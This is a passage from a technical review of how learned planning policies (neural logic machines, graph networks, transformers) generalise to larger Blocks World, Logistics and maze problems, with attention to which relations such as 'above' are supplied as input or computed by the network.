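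In Blocks World, both networks cleared the block every time, so their success rates do not reveal any difference between them. A policy can clear A without knowing which tower it is in by taking all the towers apart. Moving the wrong block may be useless but never does harm, so lack of depth only leads to extra moves. In Logistics, most of the roads lead only away from the start, so lack of depth causes failures because a truck that takes the wrong road usually cannot come back.

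The target is a random block with something on it. If the problem generator chooses evenly among its options, the target has on average about two blocks above it in a problem with ten blocks, three with thirty, and four with fifty. The growing network's averages, including the 3.5 moves, are close to these numbers. This suggests that the network went almost straight to the right tower, and that the experiment counted lifting a block and putting it down as one move. With fifty blocks, the three-layer network took about four times as many moves as necessary, but it still did much better than a policy that empties every tower, which would take about 41.

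Mao and colleagues chose the formulas for the growing network's number of rounds by hand; the network did not learn this number. In Logistics, they made sure that the number of layers exceeded the longest distance on the map. Their formula for Blocks World also relies on the generator rarely building tall towers. Fifty blocks could form two towers of 25, with A at the bottom of one of them. Eight layers of breadth 2 cannot pass information about which tower contains A up to the top blocks, so the network would again have to guess where to start. The experiment shows that extra rounds help a policy generalise to more blocks when someone matches the number of rounds to the height of the towers.

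Mao and colleagues did not examine the internals of their networks to see whether they had learned regression. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did this for a similar problem in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer to take the shuffled links of a 16-node tree and write out the path from the root to a given leaf. It got 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees right. Choosing even the first step requires identifying which branch contains the goal, and the network does this by working backwards. Its first layer combines the two ends of each link, and each of the other five can trace the path one level further up from the goal.

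The evidence for this comes from swapping layer outputs between trees. If layer 4 records the node three links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for every layer, and the network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five links.

On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. When this is not enough, it checks whether the children of the current node are leaves. A leaf that isn't the goal must be a wrong turn, so this check sometimes identifies the right move, but otherwise the network has to guess. A network can therefore learn goal regression without being told to, but when a path is too long for its depth, it also uses rules that need less computation. All the trees had 16 nodes, so the experiment provides no evidence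 about larger ones.

A network can also repeat a step by adding each output to its next input. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a single-layer transformer that climbs from the goal to the root this way, outputting one node at a time. The number of rounds grows with the length of the path, but the number of layers stays the same.

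### Who computes "above"

In one paragraph of an appendix, Mao and colleagues describe an alternative to more rounds, a single lookup for the block that is clear and above A. The chain of goals from clear(A) ends at that block.

Adding one rule for a full hand makes this a complete policy. If the hand holds a block, the policy puts it on the table. Otherwise, it picks up the clear block above A. On the four-block tower, this gives the same five actions as regression. No policy can clear A in fewer actions, because it must remove three blocks and empty the hand twice in between.

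Mao and colleagues present this as an example of "shortcuts" that "we can learn", but they assume that the domain already has the predicate "above". None of their experiments tests whether a network can learn this shortcut. Their description of the Blocks World problems does not mention "above", and the results suggest that it was absent. If it had been in the input, three layers would have been enough to find the right block among fifty, and the three-layer network should have done about as well as the growing one. Three layers also could not have computed "above" from "on" for taller towers. The growing network's plans were better because it ran more rounds.

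If "above" is in the input, the program that supplies it does the long computation. *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2003) describes this computation for PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. PDDL axioms define derived predicates, which no action may change directly. Instead, the planner applies the definition repeatedly until it yields nothing new, and the result holds only for the current state.

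Thiébaux and colleagues also found a way to translate axioms into ordinary actions, which makes this hidden work easy to count. Their definition of "above" joins two chains at a time, as in the doubling method. On the tower of four blocks, the first application adds three facts, the second adds two more, and the third adds the last one. A fourth is needed to confirm that nothing is missing. With two bookkeeping actions, the planner takes six actions before the hand moves. It has to derive "above" again whenever a move changes "on".

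They compared the two approaches on problems of up to ten blocks whose goals used "above". Plans for the translated problems were about ten times as long as those of a planner that handled the axioms internally. They also proved that, for axioms in general, no translation can keep both the problem description and the plans polynomial in size unless the complexity classes EXPTIME and PSPACE are equal. "Above" is a much milder case, since the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the tower's height.

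Adding the predicate can still be good engineering. An ordinary program computes it quickly and without errors, and a network can then learn the short remaining rule from small problems. But this approach depends on someone knowing that "above" is the relation to add.

### Right turns in a maze

Mao and colleagues say that the same technique works for finding a path through any maze without loops, but they did not test this. Always turning right eventually leads a walker through every part of such a maze. They apply this rule from the goal, before the policy makes any move, to put all the corridors in one sequence that includes the start. Goal regression then has only a single chain to follow, and they argue that a simple shortcut gives the next move.

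They don't describe the shortcut, but a small maze can illustrate one that works. The cells are numbered in the order in which the right-turn walk from the goal first enters them, with the goal as cell 1. Corridors join cells 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 4 and 6, and the policy starts in cell 6. The walk visits 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 5, 4 and 6, then returns through 4 and 2 to 1. The policy can then follow a single rule, to move to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number. From cell 6 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1, avoiding the dead ends at 3 and 5. This works in every maze without loops, because each cell except the goal has exactly one neighbour with a lower number, and that neighbour lies on the way to the goal.

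Applying the rule takes a fixed number of layers, however large the maze is. But the numbers, like "above", have to be computed first. The walk that assigns them goes through each of the five corridors twice, so it takes ten steps before the policy makes its first move.

Parallel computation can shorten this. The next corridor in the walk depends only on the current junction and the previous corridor, so a computer can link every stretch of the walk to the following one in a single round. It must then find how far along the resulting chain each stretch lies. The chain is like a tower of blocks, so this is nearly the same problem as computing "above" from "on". Doubling again solves it in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the size of the maze.

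A maze has one advantage over a tower, in that its corridors don't move. Every move in Blocks World changes "above", but one numbering of a maze's cells lasts for the whole journey. The same numbering can serve other goals if each cell stores both its own number and the highest number in the part of the maze beyond it, as seen from cell 1. Cell 4 would store 4 and 6, so cell 5 lies beyond it and cell 3 does not. A policy can then compare numbers to decide whether to go deeper into the maze or turn back.

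A walker can also follow the right-turn rule without any numbering if it remembers which way it came. Each decision then takes a fixed amount of computation and nobody has to prepare the maze, but the walk may be much longer than necessary. In the small example, a walker who starts in cell 6 and always turns right happens to reach the goal in three moves, while one who always turns left goes into both dead ends and takes seven. Both walkers always arrive, as the three-layer network did in Blocks World, and only the number of moves shows that they cannot look ahead.

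## Neural Logic Machines, which solved fifty blocks with "above" as an input

The best-known success of a learned policy on larger Blocks World problems came from Neural Logic Machines, which Dong and colleagues trained in 2019 on problems of up to twelve blocks. The trained network solved every test problem with fifty blocks using the same seven layers. It needed no extra rounds because its input already contained "above".

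### One layer of a Neural Logic Machine

A Neural Logic Machine stores features in a separate table for each arity, the number of objects a feature describes. At breadth 2, it has one table for the whole state, one for single objects and one for ordered pairs. Each table is a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of axes. For fifty objects and eight features per pair, the pair table has 50 × 49 × 8 entries.

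Every layer contains one small network per table, and three operations prepare the inputs. Expand copies a feature of x onto every pair (x, y). Reduce takes the maximum and minimum of a pair feature over all y and stores both with x. Permute adds the features of (y, x) to those of (x, y), so that the network can use a relation in either direction. If the previous layer has eight features per object and eight per pair, the pair network receives 32 numbers: eight for x, eight for y and eight for each order of the pair. It computes eight new features with 256 weights and eight constants.

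A rule from the paper shows these operations at work:

valid-move(x, y) ← moveable(x) ∧ placeable(y)

Suppose block C is on top of a tower, B is directly beneath it, and D is alone on the ground. Earlier layers have computed that C and D are moveable and placeable, and that B is neither. Expand copies moveable(C) = 1 onto the pair (C, D) and placeable(D) = 1 onto the pair (D, C). Permute then brings both values together at (C, D). The pair network can compute "and" with a weight of 10 on each value and a constant of −15. For (C, D) the sum is 5, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.993. For (B, D) the sum is −5 and the output is 0.007. In the next layer, Reduce can take the maximum over the second block in the pair to compute whether C can move anywhere.

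The small networks in these experiments had no hidden layer, so each new feature was a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. One such feature can express "and", "or" or "not", but "exactly one of the two" needs a second layer. For the harder tasks, Dong and colleagues also passed each layer's inputs to the next layer alongside its outputs, so the original relations stayed available throughout.

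The tables require a lot of computing resources when there are many objects, and Dong and colleagues suggest a limit of roughly 1,000 objects. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (2023) reduces these requirements by using sparse tensors and sampling small parts of the graph.

### Lessons from two blocks to twelve

Each Blocks World problem contains two worlds, the current one and the target, each with its own ground and its own copy of every block. A problem with fifty blocks therefore has 102 objects and 10,302 ordered pairs. An action moves a block directly onto another block or the ground. The policy chooses from 2,550 actions, most of which have no effect because something is in the way.

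The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.01 for each move. An untrained policy would almost never reach the target with twelve blocks, so Dong and colleagues used a curriculum of eleven lessons, starting with two blocks and adding one each time. The network had to pass an exam before each new lesson. To pass the final exam, it had to solve all 3,000 problems drawn from the last three lessons. Training also used problems from earlier exams, 60% of which the network had solved and 40% of which it had failed. An additional supervised task trained the network to predict whether an action was valid and what effect it would have.

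Dong and colleagues used similar lessons for two other tasks, sorting numbers by swapping them and finding a path through a graph.

| Task | Layers | Breadth | Sizes in training | Runs that passed | Success at sizes 10 and 50 | Average moves at sizes 10 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 7 | 2 | 2–12 blocks | 4 of 10 | 100%, 100% | 12, 84 |
| Sorting | 3 | 2 | 4–10 numbers | 10 of 10 | 100%, 100% | 8, 45 |
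| Path finding | 5 | 3 | 3–12 nodes | 6 of 10 | 100%, 100% | 4, 4 |

The ten Blocks World runs differed only in their random seeds, but six failed the final exam. The exam contained only small problems, so choosing a run that passed did not require any fifty-block problems.

Dong and colleagues tested one trained Blocks World network on 100,000 random problems, and it solved them all. They calculate with 99.7% confidence that its success rate is at least 99.98%. This estimate applies only to problems from the same generator. If the generator chooses evenly among its options, fifty blocks form a single tower with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁹, or about 1 in 560 trillion, so the sample almost certainly contained no such tower.

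### What the coordinates provide

Every object has four numbers: which world it belongs to, which block it is, and its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The network does not receive the numbers themselves. For each pair of objects, it receives the result of comparing each of the four, as less, equal or greater, which makes twelve relations. They include SameX, for two objects in the same column, and Above, for an object that is higher than another, even in a different tower or world. The relation "above" in the sense of the earlier sections takes three of them:

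above(x, y) ← SameWorldID(x, y) ∧ SameX(x, y) ∧ Above(x, y)

One layer can compute this for a tower of any height because the coordinates already encode the chain of "on" links. When a block lands on another, the simulator only has to copy the lower block's horizontal coordinate and add one to its height. This is much like updating "above" after each move, but it happens outside the network.

The horizontal coordinate identifies the bottom block of a tower, because Dong and colleagues place block number i in column i whenever it goes on the ground. Comparing the column of a top block with that of its copy in the target world therefore shows whether their towers have the same bottom block. With "on" alone, this would require following the chain of blocks all the way down both towers.

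### The ShouldMove rule

To show how complicated a Blocks World policy is, Dong and colleagues wrote a rule by hand for deciding whether a block should move. With slightly simplified names, its main steps are:

clear(x) ← ∀y ¬above(y, x)

matched(x) ← ∃y (y is x's copy in the other world, with the same coordinates)

unmatched-below(x) ← ∃y (above(x, y) ∧ ¬matched(y))

should-move(x) ← x is a block in the current world ∧ clear(x) ∧ unmatched-below(x)

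Suppose a tower has A on the ground, B on A and C on B, and the target is the same tower in reverse order. If A, B and C are blocks 1, 2 and 3, the current tower is in column 1 and the target tower is in column 3. All three blocks are unmatched because their columns differ, even though B is at height 2 in both worlds. C is clear and has unmatched blocks below it, so it should move. A and B are not clear, so they should stay for now.

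The rule fits into four layers of breadth 2. The first layer compares each block with its copy, and the second uses Reduce to compute "matched" for each block. The third combines that value with "above" for each pair, and the fourth uses Reduce again and adds the remaining conditions. The same four layers work for a tower of any height. If only the bottom block of a fifty-block tower is out of place, the top block is still paired with it directly.

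Dong and colleagues note that this is only part of a policy, because it does not determine where a block should go. It also misses a block that is in the wrong place but has only matched blocks below it. Adding ¬matched(x) as an alternative to unmatched-below(x) fixes the second problem without another layer.

With only "on" as input, seven layers of breadth 2 could not always identify which of two nine-block towers had the wrong block at the bottom. Towers of about this height were common in the tests. If the generator chooses evenly, the first tower in a problem with fifty blocks has about nine blocks on average.

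But a policy can solve these problems without identifying which tower is wrong. Putting every block on the ground and then building the target takes about 12 moves with ten blocks and 82 with fifty, almost the same as the trained network's averages. Such a policy needs neither memory nor "above". It moves clear blocks to the ground as long as any block rests on a block other than its target support, or any block on the ground that belongs on another block has something on top of it. After that, it puts each block on its target support once that support is in place. These rules can be expressed with a fixed number of quantifiers over "on" and the target, however many blocks there are.

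We therefore cannot tell from the success rate and the number of moves whether the network relied on "above". A policy that uses ShouldMove might not save many moves on these problems either, since few blocks in a random arrangement start where they belong. Training, guided mainly by a reward for finishing, found a combination of the twelve relations that works at fifty blocks, but it did not have to discover the transitive closure. Dong and colleagues could not read the learned rules from the weights, and ShouldMove is their illustration of what a network might compute.

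### Sorting and path finding

The sorting task also includes a transitive closure in its input. Dong and colleagues give the network a comparison of the positions and values of every pair of numbers, and "earlier in the array" is the transitive closure of "immediately before". With these comparisons, a policy can sort by repeatedly swapping any two numbers that are in the wrong order, as Dong and colleagues point out.

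The learned policy averaged 8 swaps to sort ten numbers and 45 to sort fifty, close to the minimum averages of about 7 and 45.5 for random arrays. Bubble sort, which swaps only neighbours, would take about 612 swaps for fifty numbers. The network had learned an efficient method, but the comparisons given as input had already reduced a search through the whole array to one or two quantifiers.

In path finding, the input was only the links of the graph, with the start and target marked. The network had to take a shortest path because it was allowed only as many moves as the distance to the target. Dong and colleagues say they kept this distance at 4 in the tests to restrict the number of deduction steps. If they had not fixed the distance, larger graphs would normally have required longer paths, because the graph generator links each node to its nearest neighbours on a square.

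Their supervised graph tasks have a similar limit. A four-layer network learned to recognise nodes connected by at most four links, and an eight-layer network learned to recognise nodes connected by at most six. Both were perfect on graphs of 50 nodes after training on graphs of 10.

### The same architecture with other inputs

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) still cite Neural Logic Machines as encouraging evidence of generalisation from small problems to larger ones. They also call for research on how such gains depend on the knowledge that people build into a system. No study has yet trained the 2019 Blocks World policy with and without the coordinate relations while keeping everything else the same, but several later experiments provide relevant evidence.

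*Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the Blocks World experiment with the same twelve relations. The network again solved every problem with fifty blocks, and its average reward corresponds to about 85 moves. The paper also introduced a network whose units become explicit "and" and "or" operations during training, so people can read its rules. Reinforcement learning did not produce a readable policy for this task. Imitating a working policy on seven-block problems did produce one, but it was a stack of four networks with eight layers each, so even a policy with "above" as an input can be far from a short rule.

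For the simpler task of putting one given block on another, Zimmer and colleagues provided only "on", the goal, and whether an object is the floor or has nothing on it. Here they could extract a short rule:

move(a, b) ← top(a) ∧ ¬on(a, b) ∧ (goal-on(a, b) ∨ floor(b))

The policy chooses at random among the moves that the rule selects. It puts clear blocks on the floor until it can make the goal move. This works for any number of blocks, though it may dismantle towers that are not in the way. Training found a valid shortcut that does not use "above" but can take extra moves.

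Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, used Neural Logic Machines with the standard planning predicates, which include neither "above" nor coordinates. Their network guided a search that could evaluate up to 100,000 states, rather than choosing actions itself. After training on 2 to 6 blocks, it solved an average of 73 out of 250 problems with 10 to 50 blocks. When they trained it to correct a classical estimate of the distance to the goal, it solved 187, compared with 126 for the estimate alone. An ordinary program computes this estimate by passing over the facts repeatedly, so using the estimate too moves part of the long computation outside the network. The lower score without "above" doesn't isolate the effect of that input, since the training problems were smaller than in 2019 and the method was different.

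He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning*, also used the standard predicates, with six blocks. A network trained on one task at a time, with a reward only at the goal, reached the goal too rarely to learn anything useful. They then trained on a planner's recorded actions mixed with random ones. They had not used lessons of increasing size like those of 2019, so the missing coordinates may not have caused the failure.

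A supervised task gives the clearest evidence that a Neural Logic Machine can learn a transitive closure. Luo and colleagues gave it the links of an undirected graph and trained it to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of any length connects them. They repeated one layer a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. After training on graphs of 10 nodes, the network with breadth 3 was correct on practically all pairs in graphs of 80 nodes. With breadth 2, its accuracy was between 67% and 72%. Sums can express more than maximums, but replacing the maximum in Reduce with a sum lowered the accuracy at breadth 3 to 88%, because sums grow with the number of nodes.

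Most of these graphs had so many links that connected nodes were only a few steps apart, so the test was easier than one on a tall tower would be. The training labels also specified the closure for every pair, so the network learned how to compute a relation that people had already chosen.

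## Graph network planners with and without added relations

A rough comparison with and without one added relation exists for graph networks, though not for Neural Logic Machines. Ståhlberg and colleagues, whose 2022 policy solved problems of up to 17 blocks, required themselves either to learn a policy that solves nearly all the larger test problems or to explain in logic what the network could not compute. In two domains, they then added the missing relation to the input and trained again.

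### How the network chooses an action

In each layer of the graph network, every true atom sends a message to each of its objects. Each predicate has its own small network, which computes these messages from the vectors of all the atom's objects. The graph network then updates each object's vector using the old vector and a smoothed maximum of the object's messages. Extra atoms represent the goal, so on-goal(B, C) means that B should end up on C. After the last layer, the network adds up the object vectors and converts the sum into the state's value, a single number that estimates how many actions remain.

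The policy is greedy, meaning that it works out which state each possible action would lead to and takes the action whose resulting state has the lowest value. For the goal clear(A) with k blocks above A, the correct value is 2k − 1, plus 1 if the hand is full. If three blocks are above A and the hand is empty, the value is 5. Lifting the top block of A's tower leaves two blocks above A and a full hand, which gives 4. Lifting a block from another tower fills the hand but leaves all three blocks above A, which gives 6, so the policy picks A's tower, as it should.

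With this method, the top blocks' vectors need not show which tower they belong to. But A's vector must reflect how many blocks are above it, and that information still moves down the tower by one link per layer. Two variables are enough to express it for any fixed k:

height-0(x) ← clear(x)

height-k(x) ← ∃y (on(y, x) ∧ height-(k − 1)(y))

These formulas belong to C2, first-order logic with two variables and counting quantifiers, which matches what graph networks can compute. A network can therefore fail on a domain because the domain's policy needs a third variable, or because its chains are longer than the network's number of layers.

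### Evidence that the network follows the chain

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, first trained 30-layer networks to predict the exact number of remaining actions. In Blocks World, the goal was either to clear one block or to put one given block on another. The networks trained on problems with 2 to 9 blocks and were tested on problems with 12 to 17. They found a shortest plan for all 22 test problems without having the relation "above" in their input. Across eleven tasks, they solved all 306 test problems, 300 with shortest plans. The six longer plans were all in Rovers, the planetary exploration domain.

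They also checked whether a linear function of the trained networks' final features could reproduce the quantities in the handwritten formulas. For clearing a block, it did so with a total error of only 0.16 on test problems. For putting x on y, the error was 0.96 for the separate counts of blocks above x and above y, but 0.23 for their sum, which is all that is needed to compute the value. So these networks apparently did follow the chains of "on" links. They had 30 layers in which to do it, and the problems had at most 17 blocks.

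The Rovers failures had a different cause. Each rover has its own map, so finding the nearest one means recording which locations each rover can reach. Each step on such a map involves three objects, the rover and two locations. To test this explanation, Ståhlberg and colleagues designed a simpler domain in which robot vacuum cleaners must clean one spot. The separate maps were the obstacle, as expected from the logic. When all the robots shared a map, the network solved all 20 problems with shortest plans. With separate maps it solved only 1 of 20, and limiting the number of robots to five raised this only to 4.

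### Eight domains, three failures

The 2022 networks did not have to find shortest plans, so Ståhlberg and colleagues could include domains where shortest plans are hard to find. Each policy chose the next state with the lowest value, and they tested it both with and without a ban on revisiting states.

| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Solved, no revisits | Solved, revisits allowed |
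|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Delivery (carrying objects across a grid) | 12–20 | 29–85 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gripper | 8–12 | 16–46 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Visitall (visiting grid cells) | 4–16 | 25–121 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Reward (collecting rewards in a grid) | 9–100 | 225–625 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
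| Spanner (collecting tools along a corridor) | 6–33 | 22–320 | 30 of 41 | 24 of 41 |

All these networks had 30 layers in both training and testing. The layers share weights, so Ståhlberg and colleagues could have run more of them on larger problems.

In Reward and Spanner, the distances in the test problems exceeded the network's number of layers. Some grids had 625 cells and some corridors had 100 locations. An agent cannot head for the nearest reward if the network cannot detect it.

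The network fails on Logistics for lack of breadth. A package may be in a truck, the truck at a location, and the location in a city. To decide whether the package has reached the right city, the network must follow these three links and compare the result with the package's destination city. With only two variables, the formula has to reuse the package's variable while following the links, so it can no longer check that both cities belong to the same package. The chain is short, so more layers would not help.

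### Supplying the missing relation

For Logistics, Ståhlberg and colleagues added four composed relations, such as one linking a package inside a truck to the truck's city. They kept the same 28 test problems, training method and number of layers. When barred from revisiting states, the policy solved all 28 problems, up from 17. When allowed to revisit them, it solved only 4, up from none, so it still reached many goals only because the ban kept it from going in circles. On the problems for which a classical planner found a shortest plan, the policy's plans were 5.6 times as long.

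Spanner is the only domain that tests a transitive closure. The agent walks along a corridor, picks up spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at the far end. In the original input, the relation "link" connects neighbouring locations. The added relation, link⁺, is the transitive closure of "link" and plays the same role as "above" in a tower. With link⁺, the distance to the end is the number of locations beyond the agent, which the network can count without following the corridor.

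| Input | Layers | Solved, no revisits | Solved, revisits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without link⁺ | 10 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| With link⁺ | 5 | 31 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| With link⁺ | 2 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The three networks had the same kind of training and faced the same test problems, but the number of layers changed along with the input. No network was tested with link⁺ and 10 layers, or without link⁺ and 5 or 2 layers. The baseline was also weakened. Ståhlberg and colleagues had cut the original 30 layers to 10, and had replaced the corridors of 100 locations with ones of at most 50, because link⁺ would have added about 10,000 atoms to each state and made training very slow. On these shorter corridors, 30 layers might have done well without link⁺.

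Even so, the perfect score in the last row is hard to explain without link⁺, because two layers cannot carry information along a corridor of 50 locations. Ståhlberg and colleagues think that going from five layers to two improved results by reducing overfitting. If they are right, supplying the relation also helps by letting the designer remove layers that could otherwise overfit the small training problems.

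They name "above" as the obvious relation to add in Blocks World but do not test it there. Their policy already solved every Blocks World problem without it.

### Composing relations without naming them

To add relations by hand, someone must know which ones are missing. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) wanted the network to find them instead. The straightforward way to gain a third variable is to store a vector for each triple of objects, but 50 objects make 125,000 triples. Their network stores vectors only for pairs, of which there are 2,500.

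It then adds atoms that join three pairs, (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z). Such an atom lets the network combine what it has computed about the first two pairs and store the result with the third. This step turns "x is in truck y" and "truck y is at z" into "x is at z". Training determines which relations the network composes this way.

A parameter t limits the number of these atoms. At t = 0 there are none. At t = 1, the network gets one for every x, y and z where some atom of the state contains both x and y, and some atom contains both y and z. Each further increase of 1 in t doubles the distance allowed between x and y and between y and z. In a tower of 17 blocks with only "on" as input, t = 1 covers pairs up to two links apart, and t must be at least 4 to cover the top and bottom blocks. This is the doubling method for "above", with t limiting the distance it covers.

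A small navigation task shows what t = 1 adds. A robot crosses a grid with blocked cells. The objects are the grid's rows and columns rather than its cells, so a step from column x to column x′ in row y involves three objects. The plain graph network solved 60% of the test grids, while the pair network solved 81% with t = 0 and 100% with t = 1.

The main tests used problems with many more objects than the training problems. In Logistics, for example, the networks were trained on problems with 2 to 5 cities and tested on problems with 15 to 19. All the policies avoided revisits.

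| Domain | Plain network | Pairs, t = 0 | Pairs, t = 1 | Pairs, all compositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Grid (fetching keys for locked doors) | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Rovers | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Visitall with rows and columns | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Vacuum cleaners | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
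| Gripper | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The vacuum cleaner row doesn't show how much the number of actions differed. The plain network needed 215 on average and the other networks between 9 and 11, so the plain network was apparently reaching the dirty spot by accident. The extra atoms made results worse in Gripper, which needs only two variables. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that the larger number of messages slowed training too much for the 12 hours allowed.

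The network with all compositions is in theory the most powerful of the four, but it did worse than the network with t = 1 in four domains. This may be partly because its vectors were half as long, to save memory. Ståhlberg and colleagues also suggest that the useful compositions are easier to find among fewer candidates. So when designers restrict the candidates to objects that are already related, they give the network a hint, though a much weaker one than naming the relation.

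Raising t above 1 did not improve the results in any domain. These policies had lacked the ability to compose relations over one or two steps. The network still used its 30 layers for longer routes.

### Shortest plans and general policies

Finding shortest plans in Blocks World is NP-hard, and a graph network runs in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, no graph network can give the exact number of actions left in a shortest plan for every problem.

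In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues argued that this makes the usual training objective of reinforcement learning a poor choice. That objective asks for V(s) = 1 + min V(s′), where s′ ranges over the states one action away from s. Only the exact distances satisfy this equation everywhere. They replaced it with an inequality, V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′), which requires only that some action lower the value by at least 1. Along a plan with three actions left, the exact values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the values 5, 3, 2 and 0 lead to the goal just as well. (Further terms kept each value between the exact distance and twice that distance, which they could compute because the training problems were small.)

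Replacing the inequality with the equation reduced the number of solved Blocks World problems from 20 of 20 to none. In Logistics the number fell from 17 of 28 to 1, and over all eight domains it fell from 243 of 269 to 199. The policies trained with the inequality also found good plans. Their Blocks World plans were only 4% longer than the shortest ones on the 13 problems where a comparison was possible.

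NP-hardness cannot be the whole explanation for the drop to zero in Blocks World, although the drop looks like strong support for the argument. The plain network of 2024 was also trained on exact distances, for problems of 4 to 9 blocks, and it solved all 39 test problems with up to 20 blocks. It learned to predict distances that a search had already computed, whereas the failed network of 2022 had to make its own estimates consistent with one another. The training method therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the demand for shortest plans.

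Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) found the same with a different method in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2023. Their network outputs a probability for each possible next state, and training adjusts these probabilities to reduce the expected plan length. Although this objective also favours shortest plans, the policy solved all 49 Blocks World problems, again with up to 20 blocks. Its plans were almost exactly as short as possible wherever a classical planner could check. Ståhlberg and colleagues call this result surprising. Problems with at most 20 blocks may be too small for the conflict to appear.

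The conflict is easier to see in Logistics, where the same paper separates it from the missing third variable. In each of the three versions below, the policy took the most probable action that did not lead to a state it had already visited.

| Version | Problems solved | Plan length relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Original input and objective | 36% | 64 times |
| With an atom for "the package is in the right city" | 91% | 4.5 times |
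| With that atom and a different objective | 100% | 1.1 times |

The new objective was to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without entering a cycle, regardless of the number of actions. The policy trained on it found the shortest plans, even though it no longer aimed for them. The plan lengths cover only problems that a classical planner could also solve, and this set differed between rows, but a fall from 64 to 1.1 is far too large for that to explain. This test separates the effects of the input and the objective better than the one in Spanner, because the input changed first and the objective second.

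The limits of two-variable logic did not explain every failure in that paper. In Spanner, two variables are enough and no corridor was longer than 20 locations, but the policies still failed when a problem had more spanners or nuts than in training. The agent in this version cannot turn back, so missing a spanner can make the problem unsolvable. When Ståhlberg and colleagues trained the policy with exact values instead of learned estimates, it solved every problem. They concluded that training had included too few of these unsolvable states.

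### A hundred blocks with two layers

The tests so far used at most 20 blocks, fewer than the number of network layers. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020), in *Generalized Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-layer graph network on problems with four blocks and tested it on problems with 5 to 100. The input did not include the "above" relation. With the same time limit, their method solved more of these problems than a leading classical planner. They used the policy inside a search, but report that following it greedily was enough in all but the hardest cases.

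Rivlin and colleagues' network connects every object with every other. They say it therefore escapes the limits of earlier networks on long chains, but this is only partly true. Information can reach any block in one layer but, as with a global sum, that information does not identify which of two tall towers contains A.

So the network could not have computed "above" for tall towers, and it evidently did not need to. Rivlin and colleagues describe the familiar strategy of putting every block on the table first, which does not require "above". They did not check whether their network had learned this strategy or report how long its plans were. But because the strategy exists, the network's success on problems with 100 blocks is not evidence that it computed or discovered "above".

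Their policy solved far larger problems in three of the other four domains too, including Gripper problems with up to 200 balls after training on 3, but again not in Logistics. Rivlin and colleagues suggested that the packages compete for the same vehicles, so a policy that keeps switching between goals undoes its own work. The later experiments give some support to both this explanation and the missing third variable. Supplying the right city was enough to solve most of the problems, and a policy that avoided cycles solved the rest.

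### Looking several actions ahead

A policy can also use a search for part of the chain. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aichmüller and Geffner, 2024) trains a policy that chooses among states several actions away and jumps to the chosen one. A simple search called IW(1) finds these states by exploring outwards from the current state, keeping a new state only if some atom is true there for the first time in the search.

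When a robot walks across a grid, each new cell it enters makes a new atom true, so the search finds a route to every cell the robot can reach. The policy then only has to choose a destination. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, point out that delivering n packages one at a time takes 2n jumps, however large the grid is. Longer walks still take more computation, but an ordinary program does that work before each decision.

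Their paper makes this practical for very large problems by putting the whole search tree into one graph. Each candidate state is an extra object linked to the atoms that it adds or removes, so the network can evaluate all the candidates in one pass. The earlier method encoded each candidate separately and in full.

The second change makes the search coarser. When the search tests whether an atom is new, it keeps one of the atom's objects and replaces the others with their types, so on(B, C) becomes two forms, "B is on a block" and "a block is on C". With 488 blocks, this reduces 237,656 possible "on" atoms to 976 such forms. Atoms that appear in the goal keep all their objects so that the search does not miss them.

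On the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition, the resulting policy solved 668 of 900 problems, compared with 586 for LAMA, a strong classical planner. The policy failed mainly on Floortile, a tile-painting puzzle, where it solved none of 90 problems, and on Sokoban, where it solved 13 of 90. The next table separates the effects of the coarser search and the new encoding on five sets of problems. Only the Blocks World set comes from the competition. The last three domains need more than two variables.

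| Domain | No lookahead, older encoding | No lookahead, new encoding | Lookahead, older encoding | Lookahead, new encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World (90 problems) | 76 | 76 | 78 | 90 |
| Delivery (80) | 25 | 63 | 80 | 80 |
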